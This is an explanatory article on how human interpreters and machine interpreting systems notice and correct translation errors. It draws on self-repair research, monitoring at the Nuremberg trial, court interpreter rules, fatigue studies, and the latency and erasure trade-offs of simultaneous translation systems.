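In the early 2000s, Christelle Petite adapted Levelt's method to interpreting, using recordings of eight professionals who worked from English into French and German at four international conferences. According to Şener Erkırtay's *Self-repair and motivation in legal and medical simultaneous interpreting* (2025), Petite distinguished repairs that bring the interpretation closer to the original from those that make it clearer for the audience. About 28% of the repairs improved wording that was already acceptable, nearly the same share as in Levelt's study, so repairs can't simply be counted as errors.

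Dayter (2020), in *Variation in non-fluencies in a corpus of simultaneous interpreting vs. non-interpreted English*, compared how often interpreters and people speaking for themselves produced disfluencies, meaning audible slips such as false starts, drawn-out sounds and mispronounced or broken-off words. The corpus held about 130,000 words of English from 77 speeches, press conferences and similar events, taken from United Nations broadcasts and the Russian news channel RT. Some of it was original English, and interpreters had translated the rest from Russian. Disfluencies amounted to 0.84% of the words in interpreted English and 0.34% in original English.

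Interpreters repaired 94% of these slips and the original speakers 95%. Dayter's abstract describes this as a lower number of repairs in interpreting, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison could also have missed a real difference, because one of its four counts was only five. Per 10,000 words, the interpreters made 84 slips and left about 5 unrepaired, while the original speakers made 34 and left about 2. The audience therefore heard more uncorrected slips from interpreters, mainly because interpreters made more slips.

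The 94% is less impressive than it looks because Dayter's definition covers many errors the speaker has already noticed. Someone who says "he men- mentions it" has made a slip and immediately repaired it. Dayter describes an earlier study of European Parliament interpreting in which interpreters usually completed the words they had broken off but generally did not correct mispronunciations. A mispronounced word is a better test of monitoring because the speaker has finished the word without stopping.

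Studies disagree on whether interpreters repair themselves more or less than other speakers. Dayter found more self-repairs in interpreted English. But researchers who compared professionals and trainees working from English into Hungarian found far fewer signs of self-monitoring than in ordinary Hungarian speech, and large differences between individuals. Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of speech used for comparison. Political speeches are often prepared, so their speakers have less to correct than people in conversation.

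Social expectations also affect how often interpreters correct themselves. In *Self-repair as a norm-related strategy in simultaneous interpreting*, Magnifico and Defrancq (2019) examined French speeches from 2008 and their interpretations into English and Dutch. They treated self-repair as a way of meeting professional standards and expected women to do it more often than men. They report that gender influenced the use of self-repair. Women interpreting into English also used significantly more editing terms (words and sounds that introduce a correction, such as "sorry" or "uh") than men did, but there was no significant difference among those interpreting into Dutch. An interpreter who makes more corrections may therefore be making more errors, noticing more of them, or holding a stricter view of what the audience deserves.

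### Errors of meaning

Listeners can't use these rates to judge how far to trust an interpretation. Anyone who hears the recording can notice a broken-off word, but they would have to compare it with the original to notice that the interpreter fluently said "accepted" instead of "rejected". The count of slips also excludes omissions like those in some of Dayter's recordings, where interpreters who were struggling to keep up fell silent for up to 10 seconds and left out large portions of the content.

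Zhao and Lin (2025), in *The roles of language proficiency, working memory, and anxiety*, compared how well students repaired different kinds of error when interpreting consecutively from English into Chinese, their native language. The students detected and repaired errors of vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation effectively but struggled with conceptual errors, in which the message itself is wrong. Students with better working memory repaired more conceptual errors correctly, and anxious students repaired fewer. Simultaneous interpreters would probably find conceptual errors at least as hard to catch, because they have to listen while they speak.

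Interpreters sometimes correct a word while missing the meaning of the sentence. Mirek (2022), in *Translational Self-Repairs in Trainee Conference Interpreters*, recorded seven students interpreting two popular talks from English into Polish. One speaker said of a patient, "Miguel didn't just lose his girlfriend." One student began "Miguel nie zgubił", using a verb for mislaying an object, then switched to "nie stracił", the right verb for losing a person. But the student had left out "just", so the corrected Polish sentence means that Miguel did not lose his girlfriend. In the next sentence, Miguel also loses "his entire social life". Another student, interpreting that sentence, corrected "wife" to "girlfriend" and then said that Miguel had lost his life.

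At least five of the fourteen repaired passages that Mirek prints still misstate the original. Mirek chose the passages to illustrate kinds of repair, and the students had trained in simultaneous interpreting for only two and a half months, so this proportion is not an error rate. The passages do show that a successful repair is poor evidence that the rest of the sentence is right. A repair could even mislead a listener, who might reasonably take it as a sign that the interpreter is checking carefully.

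Nobody seems to have measured what share of their meaning errors professional simultaneous interpreters leave uncorrected. Gile counted errors by comparing interpretations of a single answer with the original, but researchers would also need to know how many errors the interpreters had corrected. The closest figures come from ordinary speech. Levelt's speakers left 54% of their wrong colour names uncorrected. In a historical collection of slips that Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite, speakers corrected 50–63% of wrong words and 70–80% of wrong sounds. The collector wrote the slips down from memory, according to Levelt, and may well have missed some uncorrected ones.

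The share of errors left uncorrected is probably higher for misunderstandings than in either of those studies. Levelt's speakers could see the pattern and knew what they meant to say, whereas an interpreter who has misheard cannot see anything that would reveal the error. The rest of the speech sometimes reveals it. One of Mirek's students caught only "the United" and began to talk about energy use in the United States, then remembered that the talk was about Britain and changed the country. Context may not reveal a misheard number or a missed "not".

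### Correcting aloud, correcting quietly or leaving the error

An interpreter who notices an error can repair it or leave it alone. Petite distinguished signalled repairs, which the interpreter announces, from disguised repairs, which the interpreter works into the sentence so that the audience may not notice. Mirek cites the interpreting researcher Sylvia Kalina, who counts a deliberate decision not to correct as a strategy, for example when a correction would interrupt the flow.

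One of Petite's interpreters, whom Dayter quotes, gave a UN official's title in German and named the Economic and Social Council instead of the Economic Commission for Europe. The interpreter then said, "Entschuldigen Sie, der Wirtschaftskommission für Europa" ("excuse me, of the Economic Commission for Europe"). Because the interpreter signalled the repair, the audience knew which body was meant, and anyone who had already written down the wrong one knew to cross it out.

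Another interpreter, working into English, was describing unconditional acceptance. After a false start, the interpreter said "is not determined", and then "or is not limited by performance". The "or" disguises the repair by making the old and new versions sound like alternatives. This is smoother than an apology, and it does little harm here because the two versions are close in meaning. It would be a bad way to correct "accepted" to "rejected", because the audience would hear that the commission had accepted or rejected the proposal.

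One of Mirek's students corrected a word but left a wrong date in the same sentence. The speaker had said that Britain started using North Sea oil and gas "in due course" and that production peaked in 2000. The student said that Britain started using the oil in 2000, and corrected only the word for oil, replacing "olej", which does not fit petroleum, with "ropa". The transcript does not show whether the student noticed the wrong date. Researchers who rely on recordings therefore cannot tell how often interpreters notice an error and decide not to repair it.

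In Dayter's recordings, only one repair by an interpreter came with a "sorry" or anything similar. Interpreters may learn to avoid apologies. Mirek recommends teaching students to correct themselves as unobtrusively as possible, because frequent corrections make an interpreter sound as if they were thinking aloud. That is reasonable for small improvements in wording, but when an error changes the meaning, an unobtrusive correction may leave part of the audience with the wrong version. Levelt's recordings are somewhat reassuring, because the editing term and the first word of the correction almost always gave listeners enough information to work out what the speaker was replacing, though his speakers were not trying to hide their repairs.

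The main argument for leaving an error is that correcting it can make the next sentence less accurate. Suppose an interpreter is 3 seconds behind, has just said that the commission accepted a proposal and realises that it rejected it. Saying "Sorry, the commission rejected it" takes 2 seconds at 150 words a minute. The speaker says five more words in that time, which leaves the interpreter 5 seconds behind. In Lee's study, the sentence after a lag that long tended to be less accurate. The interpreter can catch up by talking faster or by leaving something out. If they leave something out, the audience hears the correction but cannot tell that something else is missing.

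Replacing a word immediately takes much less time. Saying "accepted, rejected the proposal" adds one word, or 0.4 seconds. Interpreters can also wait until the speaker returns to the subject and then use the correct version. This saves time but leaves the audience with the error in the meantime, and the speaker may never return to the subject. Repairs can also go wrong. Levelt found 159 cases in which two or more repairs clustered in one utterance, and *A Corpus-based Study of the Impact of Directionality on English<>Chinese Simultaneous Interpreting* (Zhai, 2021) includes failed repairs as a separate category.

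Interpreters differ in how they make this trade. Dayter describes earlier research that distinguished a lean style, which favours fluency and avoids corrections, from an abundant style, which has more explanation and repairs. The same interpreter may use both, depending on the occasion. A lean style makes sense for a mispronounced word that everyone has understood. A reversed verb or a wrong number is usually worth the 2 seconds it takes to correct, and an interpreter who is already 5 seconds behind may do better to drop a courtesy from the next sentence than to let the error stand.

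## How other people catch interpreters' errors

An interpreter who mishears "fifty" as "fifteen" usually can't tell, so someone else has to notice. A supervisor, a colleague, a bilingual listener or a reviewer with a recording could catch the error, but most of them will do so only after the audience has heard it. The organisers of the main Nuremberg trial, where the Allies prosecuted Nazi leaders in 1945 and 1946, had help from all four.

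### The monitor at Nuremberg

The Nuremberg trial was the first major international event to use simultaneous interpreting. André Kaminker, one of the best-known interpreters of the time, thought the method unsuitable for a court. He argued that speakers can check an interpreter who waits for them to finish, but not one who talks at the same time as them. Gaiba recounts in *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial* that the American delegation more or less imposed the system anyway, because consecutive interpreting would have made the trial unbearably slow.

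The court at the Nuremberg trials had 36 interpreters in three teams of 12. A monitor sat near the team at the microphones and controlled two lights. The yellow light was a signal for the speaker to slow down. The monitor used the red light to stop the proceedings, for example when an interpreter had a coughing fit or could not hear a phrase, according to The National WWII Museum's *Translating and Interpreting the Nuremberg Trials*.

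Gaiba describes the monitors as checking accuracy, as does Baigorri-Jalón (2016) in *Interpreting at the main Nuremberg Trial (1945–1946)*. In practice they seem to have checked mainly whether an interpreter was coping. Gaskin's *Eyewitnesses at Nuremberg* records the memories of two men who supervised the interpreters. Peter Uiberall, who sometimes worked as monitor, said the job was less to judge the translation than to listen to how the interpreter spoke, including any trouble with breathing. Alfred Steer, who ran the language division, knew little Russian, so he listened to the original in one ear and the Russian in the other. He waited for words that sound alike in both languages, such as "tribunal". If the Russian word did not follow within about eight seconds, he replaced the interpreter.

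These methods detect an interpreter who is falling behind, but they would miss one who fluently says "accepted" instead of "rejected". A monitor who knew both languages could catch errors like that. Steer understood German, and noticed one interpreter softening a camp guard's obscene remark about Jews into a statement that people had to "ignore" them. She had done it on purpose and refused to say the word, so monitoring herself would not have led her to correct it. Steer eventually replaced her.

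The yellow light was meant to prevent errors by keeping speakers to about 60 words a minute, the rate given in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Translation in the courtroom*. Steer thought an interpreter should stay eight to ten seconds behind the speaker, compared with the three seconds typical of interpreters today. At 60 words a minute, eight seconds of speech contains eight words, about as many as three seconds at 150 words a minute. Slowing the speaker therefore gave interpreters more time without giving them more to remember.

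Speakers often ignored the limit. The WWII Museum puts the total at six million words over 210 days, with about five and a half hours of hearings a day. That averages 87 words a minute, even counting the silences. The light could also make speakers pause too early to help the interpreter. Hans Fritzsche, one of the defendants, wrote that German lawyers and witnesses who saw it flash would obligingly pause mid-sentence, while the interpreter was still waiting for the verb.

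If an interpreter could not continue, a substitute from a second team took over. The substitutes waited in a nearby room. At first they could not hear the court, and they complained that they came in not knowing what was going on. Steer then had a sound line run to the room. After that, they could often hear an interpreter getting slower and worse, and were ready before the monitor called them. Other failures came without warning, as when one woman froze on her first day in court because she saw the defendants and thought of the twelve men in her family who had died because of them. Steer pressed the red button and found a replacement.

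### Checking the transcript the next day

Errors that got past the monitor went into the transcript. Stenographers took down what the interpreters said, and the next day members of the third team compared it with a recording of the original speech. Morris explains in *Justice in Four Voices*, a review of Gaiba's book on the trial, that the organisers set up this check because they expected errors. The check had the strengths of post-hoc review, since the reviewers knew both languages, could replay a sentence and did not have to speak while listening.

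The monitor and the reviewers sometimes dealt with the same error. Uiberall was the monitor on duty when a defence witness described planting potatoes near the Dachau concentration camp. He heard the interpreter slow down and realised that the interpreter could have handled Nietzsche but knew nothing about farming. Uiberall recalled that the reviewers had a lot of work to do in such cases. German defence lawyers who listened in both languages sometimes objected to a translation, but this time they didn't because the point was not very important.

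Uiberall did not think that any mistranslation remained in the transcript. Nobody can test this, because the recordings of the interpreters have not survived and the transcripts are polished versions of what they said. For the same reason, nobody can count the errors the court heard or work out what share of them the reviewers caught.

Reviewers can also make a translation worse. Baldur von Schirach, the former Nazi youth leader, told the court that he had served a man "der millionenfach Mord begangen hat". Uiberall translated this as "who committed murder a millionfold". An editor changed it to "a million murders" in the printed record, and Uiberall was still furious about it when he spoke to Gaskin.

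The trial's best-known correction may also have been a mistake. On 19 March 1946 the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, questioned Hermann Göring about a document that had been in evidence for ten weeks. It listed preparations for war, including the "Freimachung des Rheins". The English version translated this as "liberation of the Rhine", and Jackson treated it as a plan to free the Rhineland. Göring replied that the phrase meant clearing the river. The next morning Jackson told the court that his staff had checked the translation and that Göring was right.

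Bowen and Bowen, in *The Nuremberg Trials*, doubt Göring's explanation. The phrase was the only one of eleven items in quotation marks, which would be odd if it just meant clearing a river. Gaiba adds that the head of translation defended "liberation" as an acceptable rendering, and that Jackson or his staff had confused the Rhine with the Rhineland. Bowen and Bowen blame the court for accepting Göring as an expert on translation when it had its own translators, some with legal training. Göring knew both languages well, but he had good reason to prefer the harmless reading.

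The judges did not want to depend on live interpreting for the judgment, so Steer put about 25 people in a sealed barracks outside Nuremberg for two weeks, with no telephone, to translate it in advance. For security, the judges left the defendants' sentences out of the text they gave him. Advance translation was possible only because the judgment was written before it was read aloud, unlike a witness's answers.

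### Correcting the record in today's courts

Courts now expect interpreters to report their own errors. In Washington State, *Rule 11.2. Code of Conduct for Court Interpreters* requires them to correct "any substantive errors of interpretation as soon as possible" and to accept challenges professionally. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* require interpreters to correct any errors they discover during the proceeding, and the rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2024) have nearly the same wording.

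A disguised repair can be harmful in court. *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts, 2021) advises against offering two versions of a witness's word, such as "eyeglasses or spectacles", because listeners may mistake the interpreter's uncertainty for the witness's. A court interpreter who replaces a word therefore has to signal the repair, so that listeners know whose mistake it was.

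Even when an interpreter openly corrects an error, some of its effects remain. Suppose a prosecutor asks a German-speaking witness, "Did you know about the payment?" The witness begins, "Ja, das war nämlich so", which here means roughly "Well, it was like this", but the interpreter says "Yes". The prosecutor asks three more questions on the assumption that the witness has admitted it, and a minute later the interpreter corrects "Yes" to "Well". The transcript is now accurate, but the jurors have heard what sounded like a confession followed by excuses, and some may already have decided that the witness is evasive. As the Washington manual points out, judge and jury depend entirely on the interpreted version to assess a witness's credibility. The correction also leaves in place the witness's answers to three questions that the prosecutor might never have asked.

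When Uiberall became chief interpreter at Nuremberg, he told his colleagues never to translate "Ja" as "Yes" until they were sure that the witness meant it. He feared that a wrong "Yes" in the transcript could get a man hanged. His rule delays a single word, and only briefly, because the next few words usually make the meaning clear.

The harm from an error also depends on when people use the testimony. The Nuremberg judges had no jury and reached their verdict months after hearing much of the evidence, so they could consult the corrected transcript first. A lawyer choosing the next question has only a few seconds. Fritzsche complained that essential parts of some German arguments disappeared in translation and "never came up for discussion at all". A reviewer could later restore the missing sentences to the transcript, but the court would still not have discussed them. As a defendant, Fritzsche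 may have exaggerated, although he also admired the interpreters.

Some courts have avoided the problem by giving up simultaneous interpreting. The Israeli court that tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961 used simultaneous interpreting extensively, but interpreters worked consecutively into Hebrew, the language of the official record. Morris suggests that courts have been reluctant to use simultaneous interpreting partly because it is harder to monitor. Consecutive interpreting takes longer, but a listener who knows both languages can hear the whole original and then the whole translation, and object before the next question.

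### What a second interpreter adds

Interpreters have a duty to correct their errors, but they can't correct the ones they don't notice. A second interpreter can help with those. The US association of court interpreters and translators, NAJIT (2026), wants courts to provide at least two interpreters whenever a hearing may need more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, or 60 minutes of consecutive. They take turns, switching every 15 to 20 minutes, for example. The one not interpreting keeps listening and helps with terminology and accuracy. NAJIT recommends agreeing on discreet hand signals beforehand, including one for "a correction may be needed", and sitting within hearing distance of each other. Interpreters who work remotely need a private channel.

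Sign language interpreters in the United States have worked in pairs for decades, but many courts still have spoken-language interpreters work alone. Two interpreters who work for different parties are not a team. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT) opposes that arrangement because it compromises their neutrality and because an error by one of them affects only that party's record.

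An interpreter's partner is better placed than the Nuremberg monitors to catch an error of meaning. The partner knows both languages, has heard the original and doesn't have to compose a translation, so they have more attention free to compare the translation with the original. They also hear the speaker independently, so if the active interpreter mishears "fifty" as "fifteen", the partner may still have heard it correctly.

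But an interpreter's partner hears a wrong word no sooner than the audience does, so the partner's signal can prompt a correction but can't prevent the error. If the partner takes 1 second to recognise the error and 1 second to signal, and the interpreter takes another second to react, the interpreter has said seven more words at 150 words a minute.

A partner can prevent an error only by acting before the interpreter speaks, for example by writing down a difficult name as soon as the speaker says it. When an interpreter at Nuremberg got stuck on a technical term, the defendants Albert Speer and Hjalmar Schacht, who both spoke good English, would write the English word on a piece of paper and pass it along the dock to the defendant nearest the interpreters, who slipped it under the glass. This must usually have taken too long to help with that sentence, but the interpreter would have had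 the word the next time it came up.

### How long an interpreter can work before errors increase

Interpreters also take turns because they get tired. *Prolonged turns in interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac, 1998) studied interpreters who worked longer than the recommended half hour. The researchers assessed the quality of the interpretation and measured stress, partly through levels of the hormone cortisol. They concluded that interpreters who work for more than about 30 minutes risk a decline in quality, apparently from both psychological and physiological causes.

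Only five interpreters took part in the study, so one person making ten extra errors would raise the average by two, and a single bad day could produce much of an apparent trend. Moser-Mercer and colleagues called it a pilot study, and Korpal (2016), in *Interpreting as a Stressful Activity*, warns against generalising from it. The study gives reason to expect performance to decline at some point, but it does not establish a 30-minute limit for everyone.

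Research on sign language interpreting has similar findings. *VII. Revisiting Brasel (1976)* (Hand and Mind Publishing, 2011), a practitioner's review, found signs of fatigue after 25 minutes in three studies and recommended that interpreters change over after 20 to 25 minutes. The reviewer's own study did not include interpreters who took turns, so it could not show whether changing over prevents the decline. This leaves a gap in the case for teams, because an interpreter who has just spent 20 minutes listening closely for a colleague's errors may not be fully rested. More reassuringly, Korpal describes a study by the International Association of Conference Interpreters in which interpreters' stress was highest at the microphone and lower when they were helping a colleague.

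NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality* warns that tired interpreters may carry on for another 30 minutes before they realise that they are getting worse. It supports this only with a general reference to articles in professional blogs and magazines, so the figure deserves little weight. The idea that they notice late is plausible, though, since a tired interpreter has less attention to spare for self-monitoring. If it is true, changing interpreters at fixed intervals is safer than waiting for them to ask for relief. NAJIT's 2026 guidelines require interpreters working alone to tell the court when they can no longer meet the required standard, and an interpreter who has not noticed the decline cannot do that.

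The right length of a turn also depends on working conditions. A controlled experiment in *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2003) found that quality fell faster when interpreters worked at a distance from the meeting. Courts that follow NAJIT's advice to bring in remote interpreters when two cannot attend in person may therefore need shorter turns. At Nuremberg, turns lasted 85 or 90 minutes by most accounts, although one French interpreter remembered 45. Interpreters had breaks within these turns, because each worked from only one language and was silent when someone spoke another. Those who translated from German had the least rest.

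An outside measure of fatigue would avoid relying on the interpreter's own judgement. Uiberall listened for trouble with breathing, and *Fundamental frequency as an acoustic mirror of interpreters’ cognitive states* proposes using the pitch of the voice. The researchers reanalysed an experiment on interpreting between English and Chinese, and compared pitch with how much the interpreter had heard but not yet translated, and with time. They assumed that fatigue increases over time. A change in pitch towards the end of a speech could therefore reflect fatigue or anything else that changes during a speech, so a monitor could not yet use pitch to decide when to replace an interpreter.

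### How late a computer's suggestion can arrive

Speech recognition software can do part of a partner's job by picking out numbers, names and technical terms from a speech and showing them on a screen in the booth. Processing the speech takes time, and it takes longer if the software waits for the rest of a phrase to confirm its transcription. Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, tested how long interpreters can wait for this help.

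Eight Italian students in the last year of a master's degree in conference interpreting translated an English speech that lasted 7 minutes 15 seconds and averaged 105.5 words a minute. The researchers replaced all 25 numbers in the recording with a beep, so the students had to read them from a screen. Each number appeared after a delay, which was 1 second in the first of the speech's five parts and increased by a second with each part, to 5 seconds in the last. The researchers scored how the students translated each number and what it referred to, and three evaluators rated the accuracy and fluency of the surrounding passages from 1 to 5.

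The students never left a number out, and their accuracy on numbers was 97% at delays of 1 and 2 seconds, 99% at 3, 93% at 4 and 95% at 5. But they stumbled over 26% of the numbers at a delay of 4 seconds, up from 6% at 3. At 5 seconds, the surrounding passages became considerably less accurate, and accuracy on what the numbers referred to fell to 86%, from 100% at 3 seconds, so a student could report the right figure but attach it to the wrong thing. Fantinuoli and Montecchio conclude that interpreters can cope with a delay of 2 seconds without any loss of quality, and 3 seconds without major disruption.

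These differences rest on few numbers. The two percentages for stumbles correspond to 2 and 9 out of 35. Eight students with five numbers at each delay should have produced 40, so the results may leave one student out. The delays always came in the same increasing order, so a harder passage near the end of the speech would look like an effect of delay. Practice probably improved scores at the later, longer delays, and the researchers suggest it as a reason for the good score at 3 seconds. They also expect that professionals might tolerate longer delays, and that a faster speech or another pair of languages could change the limit.

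The limit of about 3 seconds is close to the average ear-voice span, as the researchers had predicted. Earlier studies tested real tools with delays of under 2 seconds, so software could take roughly another second to use more context before displaying a number.

The experiment measured how long interpreters can wait for a number they know is missing. Correcting a misheard number is harder, because the interpreter has no reason to wait. Suppose an interpreter is 3 seconds behind the speaker and has heard "fifty" as "fifteen". If "50" appears on the screen 2 seconds after the speaker says the number, the interpreter has 1 second to look at it, notice the difference and change the word. If it appears after 4 seconds, the audience has already heard "fifteen", and the interpreter has to decide whether to correct it aloud.

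## Machine interpreting, where text can be revised and speech cannot

Software can also interpret speech itself, delivering the translation as on-screen captions or in a synthetic voice. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, describes most commercial systems as cascades, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech, a translation model translates the text, and a synthesiser may then read the translation aloud. Newer end-to-end models translate speech directly into speech. Cascades remain common in research. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two entered in the simultaneous task at IWSLT (2026), a yearly conference that runs shared evaluations of speech translation. Like human interpreters, both cascades and end-to-end models must determine when to start translating an unfinished sentence.

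### Deciding when to translate

Researchers treat this as a choice the system makes at each step, either to read one more word from the speaker or to write one more word of the translation. The rule for choosing is called a policy.

*STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known fixed policy, wait-*k*. The system reads *k* words, then writes one word for each further word it reads. When the speaker's sentence ends, the system writes the rest of the translation. With *k* = 2, it writes its third word after reading four.

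Their example is a Chinese sentence that reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". A wait-2 system has to write the English verb after reading only "Bush president in Moscow". Theirs correctly wrote "met" because they had trained it on the beginnings of sentences, and many that began this way were about meetings. This is the same kind of guess as saying "accepted" before a German speaker reaches the verb. If the last Chinese word had meant "quarrel", the system would still have written "met".

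Training a system to translate with a short delay made a large difference. Ma and colleagues scored translations from Chinese with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. A system trained to stay one word behind scored 34.1, while a system trained to wait for the whole sentence scored only 21.8 when forced to translate one word behind. Scores were higher with longer delays: 41.0 for a system trained to stay nine words behind, and 43.2 for the whole-sentence system when it could wait.

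A fixed lag is longer than necessary for easy sentences and too short for hard ones. Adaptive policies let the system decide when it has received enough input to translate. In 2017, Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to choose between reading more input and writing more of the translation. Current systems differ in how much input they wait for. *CRESiST* (2026) compares a new word-by-word policy with ByteDance's commercial system, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, which often waited for a whole clause. The comparison covers the timing of only one sample, so it illustrates the two approaches but doesn't establish which is better.

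Human interpreters split long sentences, leave out minor details and change the order of phrases. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) argues that read/write policies, which only choose between waiting for more input and producing output, capture these strategies poorly. It tests language models that use the strategies, though so far only with text as input.

### Rewriting a caption

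A system that outputs text can replace words it has already shown. In re-translation, the system retranslates the sentence so far each time the speaker adds a word, and the new version replaces the old one on the screen. *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with systems that can only add words. One of its examples is the German sentence "Neue Arzneimittel könnten Lungen- und Eierstockkrebs verlangsamen" (word for word, "New medicines could lung and ovarian cancer slow"), in which the main verb comes last.

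| Latest German word | Caption on the screen | Words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Neue | New | – |
| Arzneimittel | New Medicines | 0 |
| könnten | New Medicines | 0 |
| Lungen- | New drugs may be lung | 1 |
| und | New drugs could be lung and | 3 |
| Eierstockkrebs | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer | 4 |
| verlangsamen | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer | 5 |

Normalized erasure measures how much text the system withdraws. Let *L*(*i* − 1) be the number of words in the previous version of the caption, *P*(*i*) the number of words at the start that the new version leaves unchanged, and *N* the length of the final version. Then

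normalized erasure = (1/*N*) × Σ [*L*(*i* − 1) − *P*(*i*)],

with the sum running over every version after the first. Here the system erases 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 13 words to produce a caption of 8, so the normalized erasure is 13/8, or about 1.63. The measure counts everything after the first change as erased. In the last step only "be" really changes, to "slow", but the four words after it count as well. It also takes no account of meaning, so swapping "could" for "may" can cost as much as reversing a verdict.

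Average lagging, which Ma and colleagues proposed, measures delay in words. Let *g*(*j*) be the number of source words the system has read when it writes word *j* of the translation, and *m* the number of translated words per source word. The sum stops at *τ*, the first translated word for which the system has read the whole sentence:

average lagging = (1/*τ*) × Σ [*g*(*j*) − (*j* − 1)/*m*].

The subtracted term is the number of source words that an ideal system with no delay would have needed. For captions that change, Arivazhagan and colleagues count a word as written only once it and everything before it have stopped changing. "New" counts as written after one German word, "drugs" after four, "may" after six, and "slow", the fourth English word, after all seven, so *τ* = 4. With 8 English words for 7 German ones, *m* = 8/7. The four terms are 1, 3.125, 4.25 and 4.375, and their average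 is 3.19 words. At 150 words a minute, that is about 1.3 seconds, excluding computing time.

Other policies can be scored on the same sentence, supposing that they all aim for the same English version.

| Policy | German words read before writing the verb | Average lagging | Normalized erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-2 | 5 of 7 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Re-translation | 7 of 7 (final version) | 3.19 | 1.63 |
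| Wait-4 | 7 of 7 | 4.19 | 0 |
| Wait for the whole sentence | 7 of 7 | 7 | 0 |

Wait-2 is the fastest but has to guess the verb. If it guesses "cause", it tells the audience that new drugs may cause cancer. Wait-4 avoids the guess but adds about two words of delay. Re-translation's delay falls between the two, but its score overstates that delay, because a viewer could already read "New Medicines" after two German words, while "drugs" counts only from the fourth.

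A caption that keeps changing is tiring to read. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) warned that a system free to revise could constantly make risky guesses on the chance that some would be right. Arivazhagan and colleagues limited the changes in two ways. They biased each new translation towards the previous one, and they kept the last few words off the screen until more speech had arrived, which is a hold in the sense of the latency budget. This reduced erasure to less than one word in five. Even with so little revision, the captions had a better balance of quality and delay than wait-*k* systems and were about as good as the strongest adaptive system tested.

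It is less clear how much revision viewers will accept. *Navigating the Minefield of MT Beam Search in Cascaded Streaming Speech Translation* (2024) reports that users care more about a responsive display than a stable one. Slator's evaluation of five meeting products, *Language Quality Assessment of AI Translated Captions*, which the translation company DeepL hosts on its website, warns that frequent rewriting can harm comprehension even when the final text is accurate. Both could be true, since people may prefer a responsive display even if its revisions make the text harder to understand.

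A rewritten caption is also a disguised repair. If someone reads "cause" and the word changes while they are looking down to take notes, they have no sign that it changed. If the system keeps only the final text, a later reviewer can't tell what that person saw.

### When the output is speech

A synthetic voice can't take back a word it has spoken. Suppose a wait-2 system speaks each word as soon as it chooses one, and guesses "cause". By the time "verlangsamen" ("slow") arrives, the voice has said "New drugs may cause lung". It could continue "sorry, may slow lung and ovarian cancer", but the whole utterance would then be four words longer than the correct sentence, which adds 1.6 seconds at 150 words a minute. A caption could replace "cause" with "slow" without falling behind.

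Whether the voice can recover those 1.6 seconds depends partly on the target language. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested systems on five English conference talks of about 10 minutes each. Spoken Chinese translations were mostly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds shorter than the English sentences, so Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 had time to catch up and its lag stayed small. Japanese translations were mostly up to 3 seconds longer, and the lag grew during the talks, exceeding 200 seconds near the end. A spoken correction in Chinese would use up the time saved on the next few sentences, but in Japanese it would add to an already growing delay.

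No documented speech-to-speech system from 2025 or 2026 seems to notice its own mistranslations and correct them aloud. Sperber and colleagues, in *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), describe current systems as rather static compared with human interpreters. According to Ding, they also observe that only humans currently choose a way of recovering from an error that suits the circumstances. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a voice assistant that can tell a user it is having trouble with a request, but describes nothing similar for the translation model released alongside it, which produces both speech and a transcript. A developer could have a product of this kind correct the transcript while the voice carried on, but people who were only listening would not get the correction.

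Machine interpreting can turn a speaker's correction into an error. In a live test at the University of Warsaw, a lecturer began a quotation with "America is...", said "sorry" and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean". One system translated this into Polish as a statement that America was sorry and a request that the audience sail around the Pacific. Another produced only the Polish for "one". The professional interpreters waited slightly longer and gave the finished quotation without the false start. In *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) counted ten times as many helpful edits of this kind by the human interpreters, including students, as by the machines. If a machine translates a human interpreter's speech, some of the corrections the interpreter signals are therefore likely to be lost or garbled.

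### Delay in current systems

ByteDance's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* advertises a delay of 3 seconds, about the usual lag of a human interpreter. Xue and colleagues measured 5.3 seconds from English into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. They compared when the voice finished each word with when it would have finished that word if the translation had been spread evenly over the original sentence. ByteDance may have used another measure or easier recordings, so its figure isn't necessarily wrong, but the delay in a long talk is likely to be more than 3 seconds.

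Even the measured averages may be too favourable. They leave out sentences the system skipped, as Lee's averages for human interpreters did, and anything the voice said after the speaker had finished. Leaving out this late speech hides some of the delay in Japanese, but hardly enough to explain an average of 9.4 seconds when the lag near the end was more than 200 seconds. Two speech recognisers also each got about 27% of the characters in the Japanese output wrong, which Xue and colleagues attribute to poor speech synthesis.

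Faster systems were less accurate. On synthetic German speeches of about 45 seconds, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0's English output lagged the speaker by 5.9 seconds and scored 88.6 on an automatic measure of translation quality. Hibiki-Zero, another end-to-end system, lagged by 3.3 seconds and scored 79.5.

Companies publish less information about newer products. Google says in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* that the translated speech stays "just a few seconds behind the speaker". OpenAI says that its translation model, released in May 2026, keeps pace with the speaker, but the company doesn't give the delay in seconds or compare the model with interpreters.

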